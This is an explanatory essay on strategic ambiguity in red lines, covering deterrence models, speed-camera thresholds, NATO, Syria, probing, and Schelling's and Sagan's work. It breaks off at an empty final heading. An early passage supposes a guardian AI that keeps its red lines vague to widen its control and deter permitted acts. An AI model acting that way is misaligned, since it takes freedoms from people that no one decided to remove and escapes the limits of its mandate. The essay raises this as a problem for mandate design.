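# Strategic ambiguity and an enforcer's incentive to keep red lines vague

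## Red lines and the parts of them that can be left unclear

Someone who sets a red line says or implies that they will respond if others cross it. Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving unclear where the line is, what the response will be, or whether there will be one. Most writing on the subject comes from international relations, where the standard example is the United States' long refusal to say whether it would fight for Taiwan.

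An enforcer, meaning whoever threatens to respond when someone crosses a red line, may have a reason to keep the line vague if it wants as little danger as possible. If people know exactly where the line is, they can go right up to it. Otherwise they have to keep some distance, so they give up some permitted acts, meaning acts that the enforcer's true line allows. This extends the enforcer's reach, the whole range of acts that people give up because of it, without any new prohibition.

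The same question arises for a guardian AI, a hypothetical, very capable AI whose only task is to prevent catastrophes and which otherwise leaves people free. If vague red lines made catastrophes even slightly rarer, the AI might have a reason to keep its lines vague, and people would lose freedoms that nobody had decided to take from them. Whether the AI would do this, and how its mandate (the written authority that sets out what it may, must and may not do) could rule it out, depends on how vague threats work.

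### Deterrence, threats and credibility

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making people expect that it will cost them more than it brings. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Deterrence* (2019), a doctrine note for military planners, puts this as an inequality: if the perceived cost of an action exceeds its perceived benefit, the adversary holds back. The fuller version also counts what holding back is worth. An adversary refrains when

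(benefit of acting − cost of acting) < (benefit of restraint − cost of restraint),

with every term as the adversary perceives it. The last term is easy to forget. On the Ministry's account, the Argentine junta of 1982 feared that a revolt would depose it if it did not invade the Falkland Islands, so restraint looked expensive whatever Britain threatened.

*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of university lecture notes, defines a threat as a pledge to harm an opponent, the target, if it acts against one's wishes. The enforcer has to act only if the threat fails. Carrying out the threat usually hurts the enforcer too, and the target knows this and may doubt that the enforcer will follow through. A threat's credibility is how strongly the target believes that the enforcer would carry it out. A target that simply compares average gains and losses is deterred when *p* × *c*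 is greater than *b*, where *p* is the chance of a response as the target sees it, *c* is the harm the response would do, and *b* is what the target would gain by acting instead of holding back.

By drawing a red line, an enforcer tells the target which acts this calculation applies to. It need not guarantee a response. *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* (Altman and Miller, 2017) describes red lines as limits beyond which a state seeking nuclear weapons "must risk triggering a punitive response". The enforcer also chooses where to draw the line. To stop a nuclear programme, it could forbid enriching uranium, building a weapon, or only testing one.

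Speed cameras are an everyday example. Drivers can read the limit on the sign, and many know that the police allow some tolerance above it, but not how much. In *Public Interest Test 1738A/21* (2021), West Midlands Police refused to publish the speed at which it issues tickets, because everyone would then know that they could drive up to that speed "without suffering any consequences". It refused again in its *Prejudice/Public Interest Test* (2024), predicting that some people would start driving at the tolerance instead of the limit. The force explained that the tolerance exists so that drivers can watch the road and not the speedometer, so it wants them to have the tolerance without planning to use it.

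In its *Freedom of Information Response* (2025), Police Scotland also withheld its thresholds, but revealed that it does not follow the national police guidance often described as "10% + 2 mph". A Scottish driver who had relied on that formula now knows that it may not be safe, but still does not know the actual threshold. Road Safety GB's *FOI request reveals tolerance of UK speed cameras* reports that eight forces would not disclose their thresholds, while London's Metropolitan Police gave its own as 10 percent plus 3 mph, or 36 mph in a 30 mph zone.

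West Midlands Police gave figures for road casualties and mentioned research showing that speeding is common, but did not compare areas where the threshold is public with areas where it is secret, so this evidence doesn't show whether the secrecy slows anyone down. The example also doesn't directly cover permitted acts. Driving at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone is illegal even if no camera reacts to it, so a driver who slows to 30 gives up nothing that the law allowed. A vague line between states, or between an AI and the people it watches over, can also deter people from acts to which nobody objects.

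### Unclear demands and unclear consequences

Most threats have the form "if you do this, I will do that". In *Constructing International Security*, a study of military alliances, Benson finds the same structure in promises to defend an ally, which consist of a condition and an obligation that follows once the condition holds. An enforcer can leave the demand unclear, so that the target doesn't know which acts cross the line. It can also leave the consequence unclear, in which case the target may not know what the response will be, or whether there will be one.

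A guaranteed £100 fine costs an offender the same on average as a one-in-ten chance of a £1,000 fine, but the guaranteed fine commits the enforcer to act every time, while the other leaves it free to do nothing in nine cases out of ten.

British doctrine divides ambiguity slightly differently, into ambiguity about the threshold, the response and the capabilities behind the response. The UK Ministry of Defence advises being clear about at least one of these, but not necessarily all three. It says the most common approach is to specify the penalty but not how severe an act must be to trigger it. For adversaries who are likely to "try their luck", it recommends the reverse, which is to define the act clearly but leave the severity of the response unstated. Ambiguity about capabilities works through the target's own fears, because an adversary with a secret weakness may suspect that Britain has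 found it.

Doubt about whether any response will come is less common in formal alliances, but not rare. Of 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter attacks on an ally, Benson counts 74 that promised to defend the ally no matter what and 139 that promised to do so only if an outsider started the conflict. The other 46, about 18 percent, contained no automatic obligation to fight. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, called this kind of policy "deterrence by uncertainty".

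Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's mutual defence clause, makes clear that members must help an ally under attack but leaves open what help they must give. An armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, and each must assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* confirms that this help may or may not involve force. According to the same page, European governments in the late 1940s wanted the United States to commit to sending troops automatically, but the United States did not want to make so specific a pledge. The vagueness therefore began at least partly as a compromise among allies, although the UK Ministry of Defence now cites it as a good example of deliberate ambiguity.

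The demand is clearer for some attacks than for others. An invasion with tanks would clearly count. NATO says that the allies must judge other acts case by case, and that "significant" cyber attacks may qualify. Jamie Shea, then the head of the alliance's division for emerging security threats, said in remarks carried in ITPro's *NATO adds cyber threats to collective response list* that the alliance does not specify how serious a cyber attack must be to trigger a collective response, or what that response would be. A government planning an invasion is therefore uncertain only about the consequence, while one planning a cyber attack is also uncertain about the demand.

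President Barack Obama's warning to Syria is harder to classify. At a press conference on 20 August 2012, Obama said that a red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" (White House, 2012). He said this would "change my calculus" and that there would be "enormous consequences". He specified the kind of weapon but not the amount, and he included moving the weapons as well as using them. He promised large consequences without saying what they would be.

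Journalists disagreed about how vague this was. ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013) argued that the press had simplified the remark, and that both the line and the consequences were less clear than people remembered. PolitiFact (2013) saw no confusion, since the question had been about using the American military and the answer described when that might happen. The transcript supports PolitiFact on the subject of the threat, because a listener could reasonably hear a threat of force, and ABC News on its terms, because Obama never said that the consequences would be military. The line became more specific as it was retold. The UK Ministry of Defence uses this case to illustrate a "specifically-defined adversary behaviour", which it gives as using chemical weapons against the Syrian population, and leaves out Obama's mention of moving them.

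### Secrecy about monitoring, bluffing and indecision

Hiding how they monitor people is another way enforcers create uncertainty, and it is easily confused with strategic ambiguity. In West Midlands Police's *Public Interest Test* (2023), the force declined to reveal its tactics on the grounds that cameras work only if drivers believe that the chance of being recorded is high "at all sites and at any time". Greater Manchester Police would neither confirm nor deny information that could show when particular cameras were inactive. In both cases, drivers know what is forbidden but not whether a violation will be seen. Hidden monitoring raises *p* for people who break the rule and does not burden people who follow it. An enforcer could publish its exact line and still keep its camera locations secret.

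Bluffing means threatening a response that one does not intend to carry out, whether the threat is precise or vague. A vague threat can also be sincere. Benson argues that an ambiguous commitment, by which he means a public promise that the defender will perhaps intervene, can be as credible as an unconditional one. In practice the two do mix, because vagueness makes bluffing less risky: an enforcer that never said what it would do is hard to catch breaking its word. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) lists this among the attractions of ambiguous nuclear language, along with keeping leaders' options open and making adversaries as afraid as possible.

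Such language is also hard to count. The broadcaster Voice of America tallied 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich judges that most were frightening allusions to Russia's nuclear strength, or gestures that didn't change the readiness of its forces. But he takes at least one episode seriously, and people who had learned to dismiss the allusions could have missed it. In late September and early October 2022, evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for the possible use of smaller nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

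Leaders may also be vague because they do not know what they will do, or because they disagree among themselves. In the crisis of July 1914, the British foreign minister, Sir Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany that Britain would stay neutral nor guarantee support to France and Russia. Benson notes that this may have reflected the tension between an emergency abroad and a public at home that was set on neutrality, in which case the ambiguity was not a strategy. A similar question arose in 2024, when President Emmanuel Macron of France declined to rule out sending troops to Ukraine and argued that one should never signal red lines to an opponent who habitually crosses them. Eurointelligence's column *The limits of strategic ambiguity* (2024) agreed with the principle but argued that Macron's version of it only exposed Europe's divisions.

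Outsiders may be unable to tell a government with a secret red line from one with no line, and official doctrine does not help them. The UK Ministry of Defence says ambiguity may help when commanders "have not yet decided" what the threshold or response might be. The difference matters when somebody demands clarity, because an undecided enforcer has to choose a line before it can publish one.

### Known and unknown odds

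Decision theorists use "ambiguity" more narrowly, for cases where the odds are unknown. When the odds are known, as with a fair die, they call it risk. A vague threat could in principle involve only risk. Benson imagines a defender that wants a 25 percent chance of intervening, and so ties its decision to whether two randomly chosen world leaders are both taller than a third. (The actual chance is about one in three, but this doesn't affect the point.) Benson calls such a commitment ambiguous, but a decision theorist would call it risky, because everybody can work out the odds even though nobody knows beforehand whether help will come.

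Suppose an act would gain someone 10, but the enforcer's response would make them lose 50. If the chance of a response is known to be 25 percent, the expected loss is 12.5, and someone who goes by averages holds back. Now suppose the chance could be anything from 5 to 45 percent, with no reason to favour one figure over another. The midpoint is still 25 percent, but a hopeful person who plans on 5 percent expects to lose 2.5 and goes ahead, while a cautious one who plans on 45 percent expects to lose 22.5 and holds back. Some people dislike unknown odds more than known odds with the same average, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A vague threat deters these people more than a known 25 percent chance would.

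Real threats are nearly always of the second kind. No Syrian official in 2012 could have calculated the chance that a given shipment of chemical weapons would lead to American missile strikes. The effect of such a threat depends on the recipient's temperament as well as the enforcer's strength. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly expects vagueness to deter risk-averse adversaries and thinks risk-prone ones respond better to a clear red line. It offers no data for this, and says in the same chapter that nobody has ever measured deterrence empirically.

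## How an unclear line deters acts the enforcer would not punish

If the punishment is severe, even a small chance of crossing an unclear line may deter people. A simple model shows how large this effect can be and when it reverses. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

### A model with one line

In a simple model, each act has a danger rating from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). The enforcer's true line is at 0.7, so it punishes every act rated 0.7 or higher and ignores the rest. Each act is worth *g* to the person who does it, and punishment reduces their payoff by *F*. People choose whatever gives them the highest expected payoff, and they know that the enforcer will catch and punish every crossing.

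If the enforcer publishes its line at 0.7 and *F* is greater than *g*, people do whatever they like below the line and nothing above it. A harsher punishment would change nothing, because everybody already obeys.

Now suppose the enforcer keeps the line secret, and people think it could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0, with every position equally likely. The chance that an act of danger *x* in this range crosses the line is (*x* − 0.4)/0.6. People give up the act when this chance times *F* is greater than *g*, which means that they give up every act above

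0.4 + 0.6 × (*g*/*F*).

| Punishment | People give up acts above | Permitted acts lost | Forbidden acts that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = 1.25*g* | 0.88 | none | 0.70 to 0.88 |
| *F* = 2*g* | 0.70 | none | none |
| *F* = 4*g* | 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.70 | none |
| *F* = 10*g* | 0.46 | 0.46 to 0.70 | none |

With *F* = 10*g*, people give up about a third of the permitted range. An act at 0.5 has only a one-in-six chance of being over the line, but the expected loss is about 1.67*g*, which is more than the gain of *g*. With *F* = 1.25*g*, the vague line deters less than a published one. An act at 0.8 has a two-in-three chance of bringing punishment, but the average loss is only 0.83*g*, so people go ahead with an act that a clear line would have stopped.

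The same unclear line can deter people with little at stake from permitted acts and still fail to deter the most motivated people from forbidden ones. If the punishment is a loss of 10, someone who gains 1 from each act stops at 0.46, while someone who gains 8 continues to 0.88.

### The twice-the-gain condition

Call the true line *T*, and suppose people think that the line could be anywhere up to a distance *s* on either side of it. They then give up every act above

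*T* − *s*(1 − 2*g*/*F*).

A vague line centred on the true one deters acts below the true line only if the penalty, *F*, is more than twice the gain, *g*. This is because, as far as people know, an act exactly at the true line has an even chance of being forbidden, so they weigh only half the penalty against the gain.

The condition holds for any belief that puts half the probability on each side of the true line, even if some positions are more likely than others. If people suspect that the enforcer is lenient, and see only a one-in-four chance that the line is as low as 0.7, the penalty has to be more than four times the gain to deter them. Doubts about the enforcer's resolve also increase the penalty needed. If people see only an even chance that the enforcer will punish a crossing, the original factor of two becomes four.

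Vagueness extends an enforcer's reach most when the penalty is far larger than the gain. As the penalty grows, 2*g*/*F* shrinks towards zero and people retreat towards *T* − *s*, the strictest position they consider possible. At that limit, reach grows one for one with the spread, so widening the doubt by 0.1 on each side deters another 0.1 of permitted acts. If the penalty is less than twice the gain, widening the doubt lets more forbidden acts through.

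People in this position might prefer a stricter rule if it were clear. Someone who stops at 0.46 because the line at 0.7 is vague would gain from a published line at 0.6. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find it unsurprising that large corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept less favourable rules if those rules are clear.

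### Choosing how far to go

In the model above, people accept or reject many separate acts. Often they instead choose how far to take a single activity, such as how fast to drive or how much to pollute. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, analysed this choice for firms that must meet standards such as "reasonable" care and learn only afterwards where a court draws the line. They found that uncertainty has two opposing effects. A firm that goes too far may escape liability, which weakens its reason to hold back. But each reduction in the activity also lowers the chance that the firm will have to pay at all, which can lead it to hold back more than the law requires. Either effect can be the stronger one, even when the firm's beliefs centre exactly on the true standard.

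With a fixed fine, an unclear line can lead a firm either to go as far as possible or to stop well short of the real line, depending on the size of the fine. For example, a factory might gain 100 by going all the way to 1.0 and proportionately less by stopping earlier. The line is at 0.7 and the fine is 50. If the line is public, the factory stops there and keeps 70, since going all the way would leave it with only 50. If it thinks the line could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0, stopping at 0.4 brings 40, stopping at 0.7 brings 45 on average, and going all the way brings 50, so it goes all the way. With a fine of 70, the same three choices bring 40, 35 and 30, so the factory stops at 0.4.

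Calfee and Craswell show that the right fixed fine is the extra harm from going slightly further, divided by the extra chance of punishment. When there is more doubt about the standard, that chance rises more slowly with each step, so the fine has to be larger. A firm may become too cautious if barely breaking the standard makes it liable for the full harm it caused. If it owes only the harm beyond what the standard allows, a slight violation costs almost nothing, and in their model uncertainty can then only make firms go too far.

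### Unknown odds

So far the analysis has assumed that people treat every position of the line as equally likely, although an enforcer that says nothing gives them no grounds for this. Suppose someone with ambiguity aversion adds ten percentage points to the chance of punishment for any act that might be over the line. An act at the true line then seems 60 percent likely to be punished, and vagueness deters some acts the enforcer would not punish once the penalty is more than about 1.67 times the gain. With *F* = 2*g*, a person who goes by averages would stop at 0.70, while the ambiguity-averse person stops at 0.64.

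In the extreme case, people plan for the strictest line they consider possible. They give up everything above 0.4 as soon as *F* is greater than *g*, so the twice-the-gain condition no longer matters. A hopeful person who plans for the most lenient line does everything up to 1.0, whatever the penalty. Laboratory experiments, covered in a later section, have tested whether people lean toward the strict or the lenient assumption.

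Risk aversion, a dislike of gambles even when the odds are known, is a separate trait. Calfee and Craswell show that it also makes firms more cautious when violators must pay for the full harm they cause. A timid person may have both traits, so if that person keeps well away from a vague line, an observer can't easily tell which trait is responsible.

### Probing and salami tactics

People who can act repeatedly can revise their first guess. Suppose someone faces a penalty of 10*g* and starts with an act at 0.46. It goes unpunished, so the line must be between 0.46 and 1.0. By the same calculation as before, an act at 0.51 is now worthwhile. If that also goes unpunished, the next steps are 0.56, 0.61, 0.65 and 0.68. The seventh act, at 0.71, crosses the line and is punished. By then the person knows that the line is between 0.68 and 0.71 and has recovered nearly all the permitted acts that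 the vague line had deterred.

This person did whatever seemed worthwhile at the time and never planned to explore. Someone who expects to use the knowledge for years has more reason to probe, and can reduce the overshoot by taking smaller steps.

In practice, probing is often less risky than this, because the prober can disguise it. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Schelling describes states that stop a convoy or fly over a border and, if they meet resistance, pretend it was a mistake. If nobody objects, they continue or do more. This can move the line as well as locate it, since every intrusion the enforcer tolerates becomes a precedent. Schelling compares this to a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades about, arguing each time that nothing has changed, until the parents are calling out not to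 swim too far.

Writers on strategy call this salami tactics, because the target takes what it wants slice by slice. Slantchev imagines a Soviet campaign against West Berlin that begins with military advisers in East Germany. Tank brigades follow, supposedly for training, and then border incidents, an army division to keep order, and the closing of the road to the city. No single step is plainly an invasion. Slantchev's remedy is a trip-wire of American troops stationed in Europe. The Soviet army could then advance only by attacking in strength and killing many of them. Such an attack would leave no doubt about Soviet intentions and make it very hard for the United States not to respond.

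Vagueness makes salami tactics easier, but they don't depend on it. *Salami Tactics*, a study of territorial expansion, defines them as repeated small faits accomplis, changes that one side makes without the other's consent and leaves it to accept or reverse. The study finds that they are most attractive when retaliation would do serious harm, when the change is easy to make and hard to undo, when the rival doesn't fear further losses, and when more gains are available. None of these conditions requires an unclear line. In a formal model by Fearon, one state repeatedly presents another with a new division of territory, which the other must accept or fight to reverse. The result looks like salami tactics, although the model has no secret line. An enforcer that publishes its line may therefore still lose ground if each change is too small to fight over.

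*Salami Tactics* points out that even when the rival reverses a fait accompli, the aggressor gains information about what the rival values and how willing it is to compete.

### How enforcement reveals the line

People also learn from what happens to others. If the enforcer leaves one person's act at 0.65 unpunished but punishes another's at 0.75, everyone who hears of both cases knows that the line is between them. With a penalty of 10*g*, they now give up only acts above 0.66, instead of all those above 0.46.

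Frequent enforcement therefore makes mistaken beliefs hard to sustain. Suppose everyone sees the outcomes of 19 acts scattered at random over the whole scale. On average, the gap between the most dangerous act that went unpunished and the least dangerous act that was punished is about 0.1. After 99 acts, it is about 0.02.

People learn where the line is more slowly if the enforcer misses some crossings, because an unpunished act then proves less. This is one reason secrecy about monitoring can help keep the line secret. Deterrence also limits the evidence. When a severe penalty keeps everyone below 0.46, there are no cases between 0.46 and 0.70 to learn from, and people can go on believing that the line is much stricter than it is. Evidence is scarcer for nuclear threats, which governments very rarely test, than for speed cameras, which drivers test every day.

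An enforcer can also slow learning by being erratic. Schelling suggests that a state whose commitments are unclear in their details may benefit from a reputation for "being occasionally unreasonable", and compares this to placing booby traps at random. In the model, people who got away with an act below 0.7 could not be sure it was safe to repeat, but only because the enforcer would sometimes punish such acts even though its own line permits them.

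According to *Escalation Management in Ukraine* (2023), Russian President Vladimir Putin manipulated uncertainty during the war to deter NATO from supporting Ukraine. US President Joe Biden wanted to help Ukraine without a war between NATO and Russian forces, and the United States gradually reduced the uncertainty through a strategy of "learning by doing." The Washington think tank Defense Priorities reports that by 2024, Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky and some Western commentators had concluded from the many red lines already crossed that the West could do almost anything without worrying about escalation.

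That conclusion goes further than the evidence. In the model, an unpunished act at 0.6 shows only that the line is above 0.6. The chance that an act at 0.9 is over the line falls from 83 to 75 percent, but the act remains a very bad bet for anyone who faces a severe penalty.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling (1980) analysed a different kind of uncertain threat in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling argues that an enforcer generally has to threaten that it *will* act. If it says only that it *may* act, it admits that it has kept the decision for itself, and the opponent can guess that it will prefer to avoid the consequences of acting. If the opponent then goes ahead and nothing happens, the enforcer has confirmed the guess.

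An uncertain threat can work if the outcome is partly outside the enforcer's control. A government might not choose nuclear war over a small act of aggression, but a crisis could lead to war anyway through a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misjudged response. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance. It can be credible even if the enforcer would not want to carry it out. If one of two people in a rowing boat threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe it, but rocking the boat might persuade them. The danger has to be real, since a government can't create it just by announcing that the chance of war has risen from 2 to 7 percent.

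This kind of threat has an uncertain outcome, but its line can still be clear. Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that has a fixed chance each day of starting a total war. The box's owner tells the opponent the exact odds, states its demands, and shows that the box cannot be stopped until the opponent complies. If an enforcer attached such a box to a published line at 0.7, people could still do everything below 0.7 without fear.

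Probing can't weaken Schelling's threat the way it weakens an unclear line with reliable enforcement. When enforcement is reliable, an act that goes unpunished once is safe to repeat. Under Schelling's threat, escaping war once is little evidence that the act is safe. If each violation has a 5 percent chance of starting a war, the fourteenth is as dangerous as the first, and the chance of at least one war over all fourteen is slightly more than half.

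The enforcer shares the danger, however, and may gain little by accepting it. Slantchev works through a case in which a defender doesn't know whether its challenger is weak or tough. A weak challenger gets 10 if it attacks and the defender gives way, −10 if it backs down, and −15 if there is a war, so it backs down only if the chance of war is above 80 percent. A tough challenger attacks regardless. A defender that could only threaten a certainty of war would resist if it thought the chance of a tough challenger was below 80 percent. Being able to threaten an 80 percent chance of war raises this limit only to about 83 percent.

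Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, shows that the shared risk can even weaken deterrence. In this model, a defender builds up its conventional forces, a challenger decides whether to attack, and any war between them might turn nuclear by accident. This danger strengthens deterrence when the defender only needs to make war worse for the challenger. But it also makes war worse for the defender, so it weakens deterrence when the challenger already doubts that the defender will fight, and the defender may need larger conventional forces to make its threat believable. Accidents also become more likely the longer a war lasts, so both sides have a reason to end it quickly, sometimes by using more force. Schram suggests this explains why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so decisively, when earlier theories had predicted restraint.

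## What an enforcer gains by not saying where the line is

### Freedom not to act

A government that is vague about how it will respond can decide once the line is crossed, without having to either carry out a specific threat or break its word in public. The United States took this approach to chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s. It promised an "absolutely overwhelming" response to an attack but would not say whether the response would be nuclear. Officials called this "calculated ambiguity".

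President George H. W. Bush used that freedom in the Gulf War. According to *The Commitment Trap* (Sagan, 2000), Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. James Baker, the secretary of state, then "deliberately left the impression" with Iraq's foreign minister that Bush might. Bush also wrote to Saddam Hussein, warning of a "terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, destroying Kuwait's oil installations, or launching terrorist attacks on coalition members. Iraq didn't use the weapons, but it did set fire to the oil fields and order terrorist attacks. Bush could choose how to respond because he had never said what the price would be.

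Sagan argues that vague threats leave an enforcer less freedom than they seem to. Opponents know that leaders bluff, so a threat shouldn't change their view of the enforcer's strength or interests. It changes only the consequences of doing nothing, because a leader who ignores their own warning loses reputation at home and abroad. A threat therefore deters more than silence only if it also makes the enforcer more likely to act, which Sagan calls the commitment trap. In *Responding to Chemical and Biological Threats*, Sagan applies this to both ambiguous and clear threats, and asks whether the extra deterrence is worth a greater chance of nuclear war if deterrence fails.

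A survey experiment with 1,001 American adults tested part of this argument in 2023. Participants read about a crisis in which a fictional President Smith posted one of three messages. In the mildest, Smith reported only that North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. In the vague threat, Smith added that the response would be overwhelming and that all military options were on the table. In the explicit threat, Smith promised to strike back with nuclear weapons. North Korea then attacked Okinawa, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and Smith retaliated with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

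When Smith used conventional weapons, people who had read the vague threat approved of his handling of the crisis about as much as those who had read no threat, while those who had read the explicit threat approved significantly less. Among people who had read the vague threat, a nuclear strike was also less popular than a conventional one. In a follow-up experiment, people thought a nuclear strike about as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one, so participants hadn't simply missed the hint.

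These results are evidence against the commitment trap in American public opinion. But Smith always struck back in some way, so the experiment didn't test what happens to a president who threatens vaguely and then does nothing. Presidents also care about allies and enemies. And a president who wrongly expects the public to punish a retreat may feel just as bound by a threat as one who is right.

The freedom to back out also makes the threat less believable, so vagueness helps the enforcer most when the target takes the hint seriously and the enforcer's own public doesn't treat it as a promise. Even then, it may not work for long. Bush and Baker both revealed in their memoirs that they had ruled out nuclear retaliation, and Sagan expects future presidents will have to make more explicit threats so they don't seem to be repeating the bluff.

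### Hiding weakness

An enforcer may also be vague because it couldn't carry out its threat. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that wants to deter a big one from attacking. The small power is vague about its weapons rather than its red line.

The small power begins without advanced weapons and decides whether to pay for a programme that may fail. After learning the result, it decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack. It may be a dove that dislikes war, a hawk that attacks whatever the inspectors find, or an opportunist that attacks only if the small power seems unarmed. The small power doesn't know which type it faces.

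An unarmed small power has an obvious reason to refuse inspections, but we might expect an armed one to show its weapons. Baliga and Sjöström explain the armed power's silence by adding a small chance that the small power is "crazy", meaning that it might, for example, share its weapons with terrorists. If the small power revealed its weapons, the big power might conclude that it was crazy, and then even some dovish big powers would attack.

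The following invented numbers fit the model. The big power's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and it loses a further 10 if its opponent is armed. If it leaves an armed opponent alone, it loses 5 when that opponent is normal and 20 when it is crazy. One in ten opponents is crazy. The small power loses 4.5 by running a weapons programme, which works half the time. If attacked, it loses 21 without weapons and 1 with them.

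| | Weapons revealed | Weapons kept unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small power is armed | 50% | 35% |
| Chance of attack if it is armed | 32.5% | 45% |
| Chance of attack if it is unarmed | 50% | 45% |
| Overall chance of attack | 41% | 45% |

Visible weapons both discourage an attack and reduce the damage if one comes, so every small power tries to build them. Hidden weapons only reduce the damage, so they are worth less, and normal small powers try to build them only two-thirds of the time. Doubt about whether a state is armed still deters opportunists only if normal states sometimes build weapons.

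In this example, the big power attacks slightly more often under ambiguity, sometimes by mistake, but is still better off whatever its type because it faces fewer armed opponents. This result depends on the cost of weapons. If they are so expensive that the small power wouldn't build them even under inspection, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably build them anyway, and opportunists would rather know whether it has.

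The big power can sometimes benefit from talking first. In another equilibrium of the model, some opportunists demand inspections and accept that the small power will then try to arm. Hawks and doves both send a friendly message to discourage the small power from arming, which works only if the sender isn't much more likely to be a hawk than a dove.

Baliga and Sjöström's main example is Iraq, which had chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but not at the end of the decade, and was evasive about them both times. They cite a 2006 account in which Saddam told his inner circle that the weapons were gone but "flatly rejected" a suggestion to remove all doubt, because he thought it would encourage his enemies to attack. The United States and its allies still invaded in 2003, which shows the risk of hiding weakness from an opponent that fears the weapons more than it fears a war. The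 ambiguity wasn't necessarily a mistake when Saddam chose it, because a hawk would have invaded in either case, and an opportunist might have invaded sooner if it had been sure that Iraq was unarmed.

### Leaving no safe space below the line

Enforcers can rarely check everything. If they announce what they will check, people may ignore the rules everywhere else. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) studies this problem through school exams, using speeding as a metaphor. Students who know which topics will be on the test can skip the others. If they don't know, they may study everything, or they may decide there is too much to learn and give up.

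Suppose the police can watch a tenth of the roads and the fine for speeding is 100. If they keep the locations secret, a speeding driver expects to lose 10 on average. A driver who gains 5 from speeding then obeys the limit everywhere, while one who gains 20 speeds everywhere. If the police announce the locations, both drivers slow down on the watched tenth and speed on the rest. Secrecy therefore works better when a driver gains little from speeding, and an announcement works better when the gain is larger. Lazear similarly advises schools to announce the exact requirements to students who find learning hard and to be less specific with those who find it easy.

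This supports secrecy about monitoring more than secrecy about the rule. The school wants students to learn the topics that aren't on the test, and the police want drivers to obey the limit on roads they aren't watching. An enforcer with a red line has no such reason to discourage acts below it unless those acts are dangerous, perhaps because people who go close to the line sometimes cross it by accident. If the acts are harmless, deterring them only gives the enforcer control over more behavior.

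Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) make a stronger case for announcing in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*. They imagine 100 people, of whom 50 would never commit a crime and 50 would commit one unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, each person has only a 50% chance of being checked, so all 50 potential criminals offend. Now suppose half of each group has brown eyes. If the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, only the 25 potential criminals with other eye colours offend.

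Such a crackdown is random because eye colour has nothing to do with crime, but it works only if people know about it in advance and can't switch groups. The police should concentrate their patrols if a little policing deters hardly anyone and a lot deters many, but spread them evenly if each extra patrol deters fewer people than the last.

Police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders announced which section of a motorway they would monitor and during which six hours, but not the direction or the exact place. They also generally hid the radar, so that drivers couldn't slow down beside it and then speed up again. Drivers on the announced sections had a 20 to 24 percent chance of passing a working radar, compared with less than 2 percent at other times. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate from data for 2000 to 2003 that announcements reduced speeding by between 2 and 19 percent, depending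 on the road and the statistical method. The estimate compares announced periods with unannounced ones, so it doesn't directly show whether total secrecy would have led to more speeding overall.

Hernández, Neeman and Zultan (2023), in *Deterrence of Unwanted Behavior*, tested the choice in a laboratory. Participants could take a safe payment of 5 or break a rule and risk a fine. For some, a colour on the screen was related to whether enforcement was currently strict or lax. Concentrating enforcement in this way reduced violations when breaking the rule paid 50 and the fine was 10. It made no difference when the gain and the fine were both 30, and it increased violations when breaking the rule paid 10 and the fine was 50. As in the speeding example, openness worked better against people with more to gain.

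An enforcer gains less from openness when people can move or conceal what they do. The Cato Institute (2022) notes that random audits work better than predictable ones when monitoring is costly and people can hide their misconduct.

### Influence beyond the stated rule

When a powerful enforcer's rule is unclear, people may start asking what the enforcer wants. In *Blurred lines, sharp tools*, Tang argues that the Chinese government benefits from this. China has declared four red lines, covering Taiwan, democracy and human rights, its political system, and its right to development, but it rarely says which acts cross them. Its laws use terms such as "acts of secession" and "interference" that are broad enough to fit many cases.

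China's reactions are also hard to predict. It responds furiously to some American arms sales to Taiwan and hardly at all to others. When Lithuania let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese Representative Office" in 2021, China blocked Lithuanian goods and pressured European companies with ties to Lithuania. Tang writes that this uncertainty "compels self-censorship", as governments avoid policies that might offend Beijing even when those policies would serve the national interest. Tang advises companies to study Chinese speeches and party slogans as well as the law. Companies that do this are already trying to anticipate the government's wishes, without the government having to issue an order or defend one.

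The mechanism is plausible, and it matches the earlier model, in which people give up the most when the penalty is far larger than what they stand to gain. Most companies give up little by avoiding a remark about Taiwan, but they could lose a great deal if they were shut out of the Chinese market. Occasional severe punishments are enough to sustain the fear. But Tang's article is an opinion piece, and most of its examples are acts that governments went ahead with and China punished. These examples show why others might hold back, but not how many did. Self-censorship is also hard to measure, because a government that quietly drops a plan seldom explains why.

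This influence has limits. According to Tang, other countries respond to the uncertainty by arming themselves, forming alliances and spreading their risks. If China ignores too many apparent crossings, they may also conclude that it won't enforce its red lines.

### Being misread

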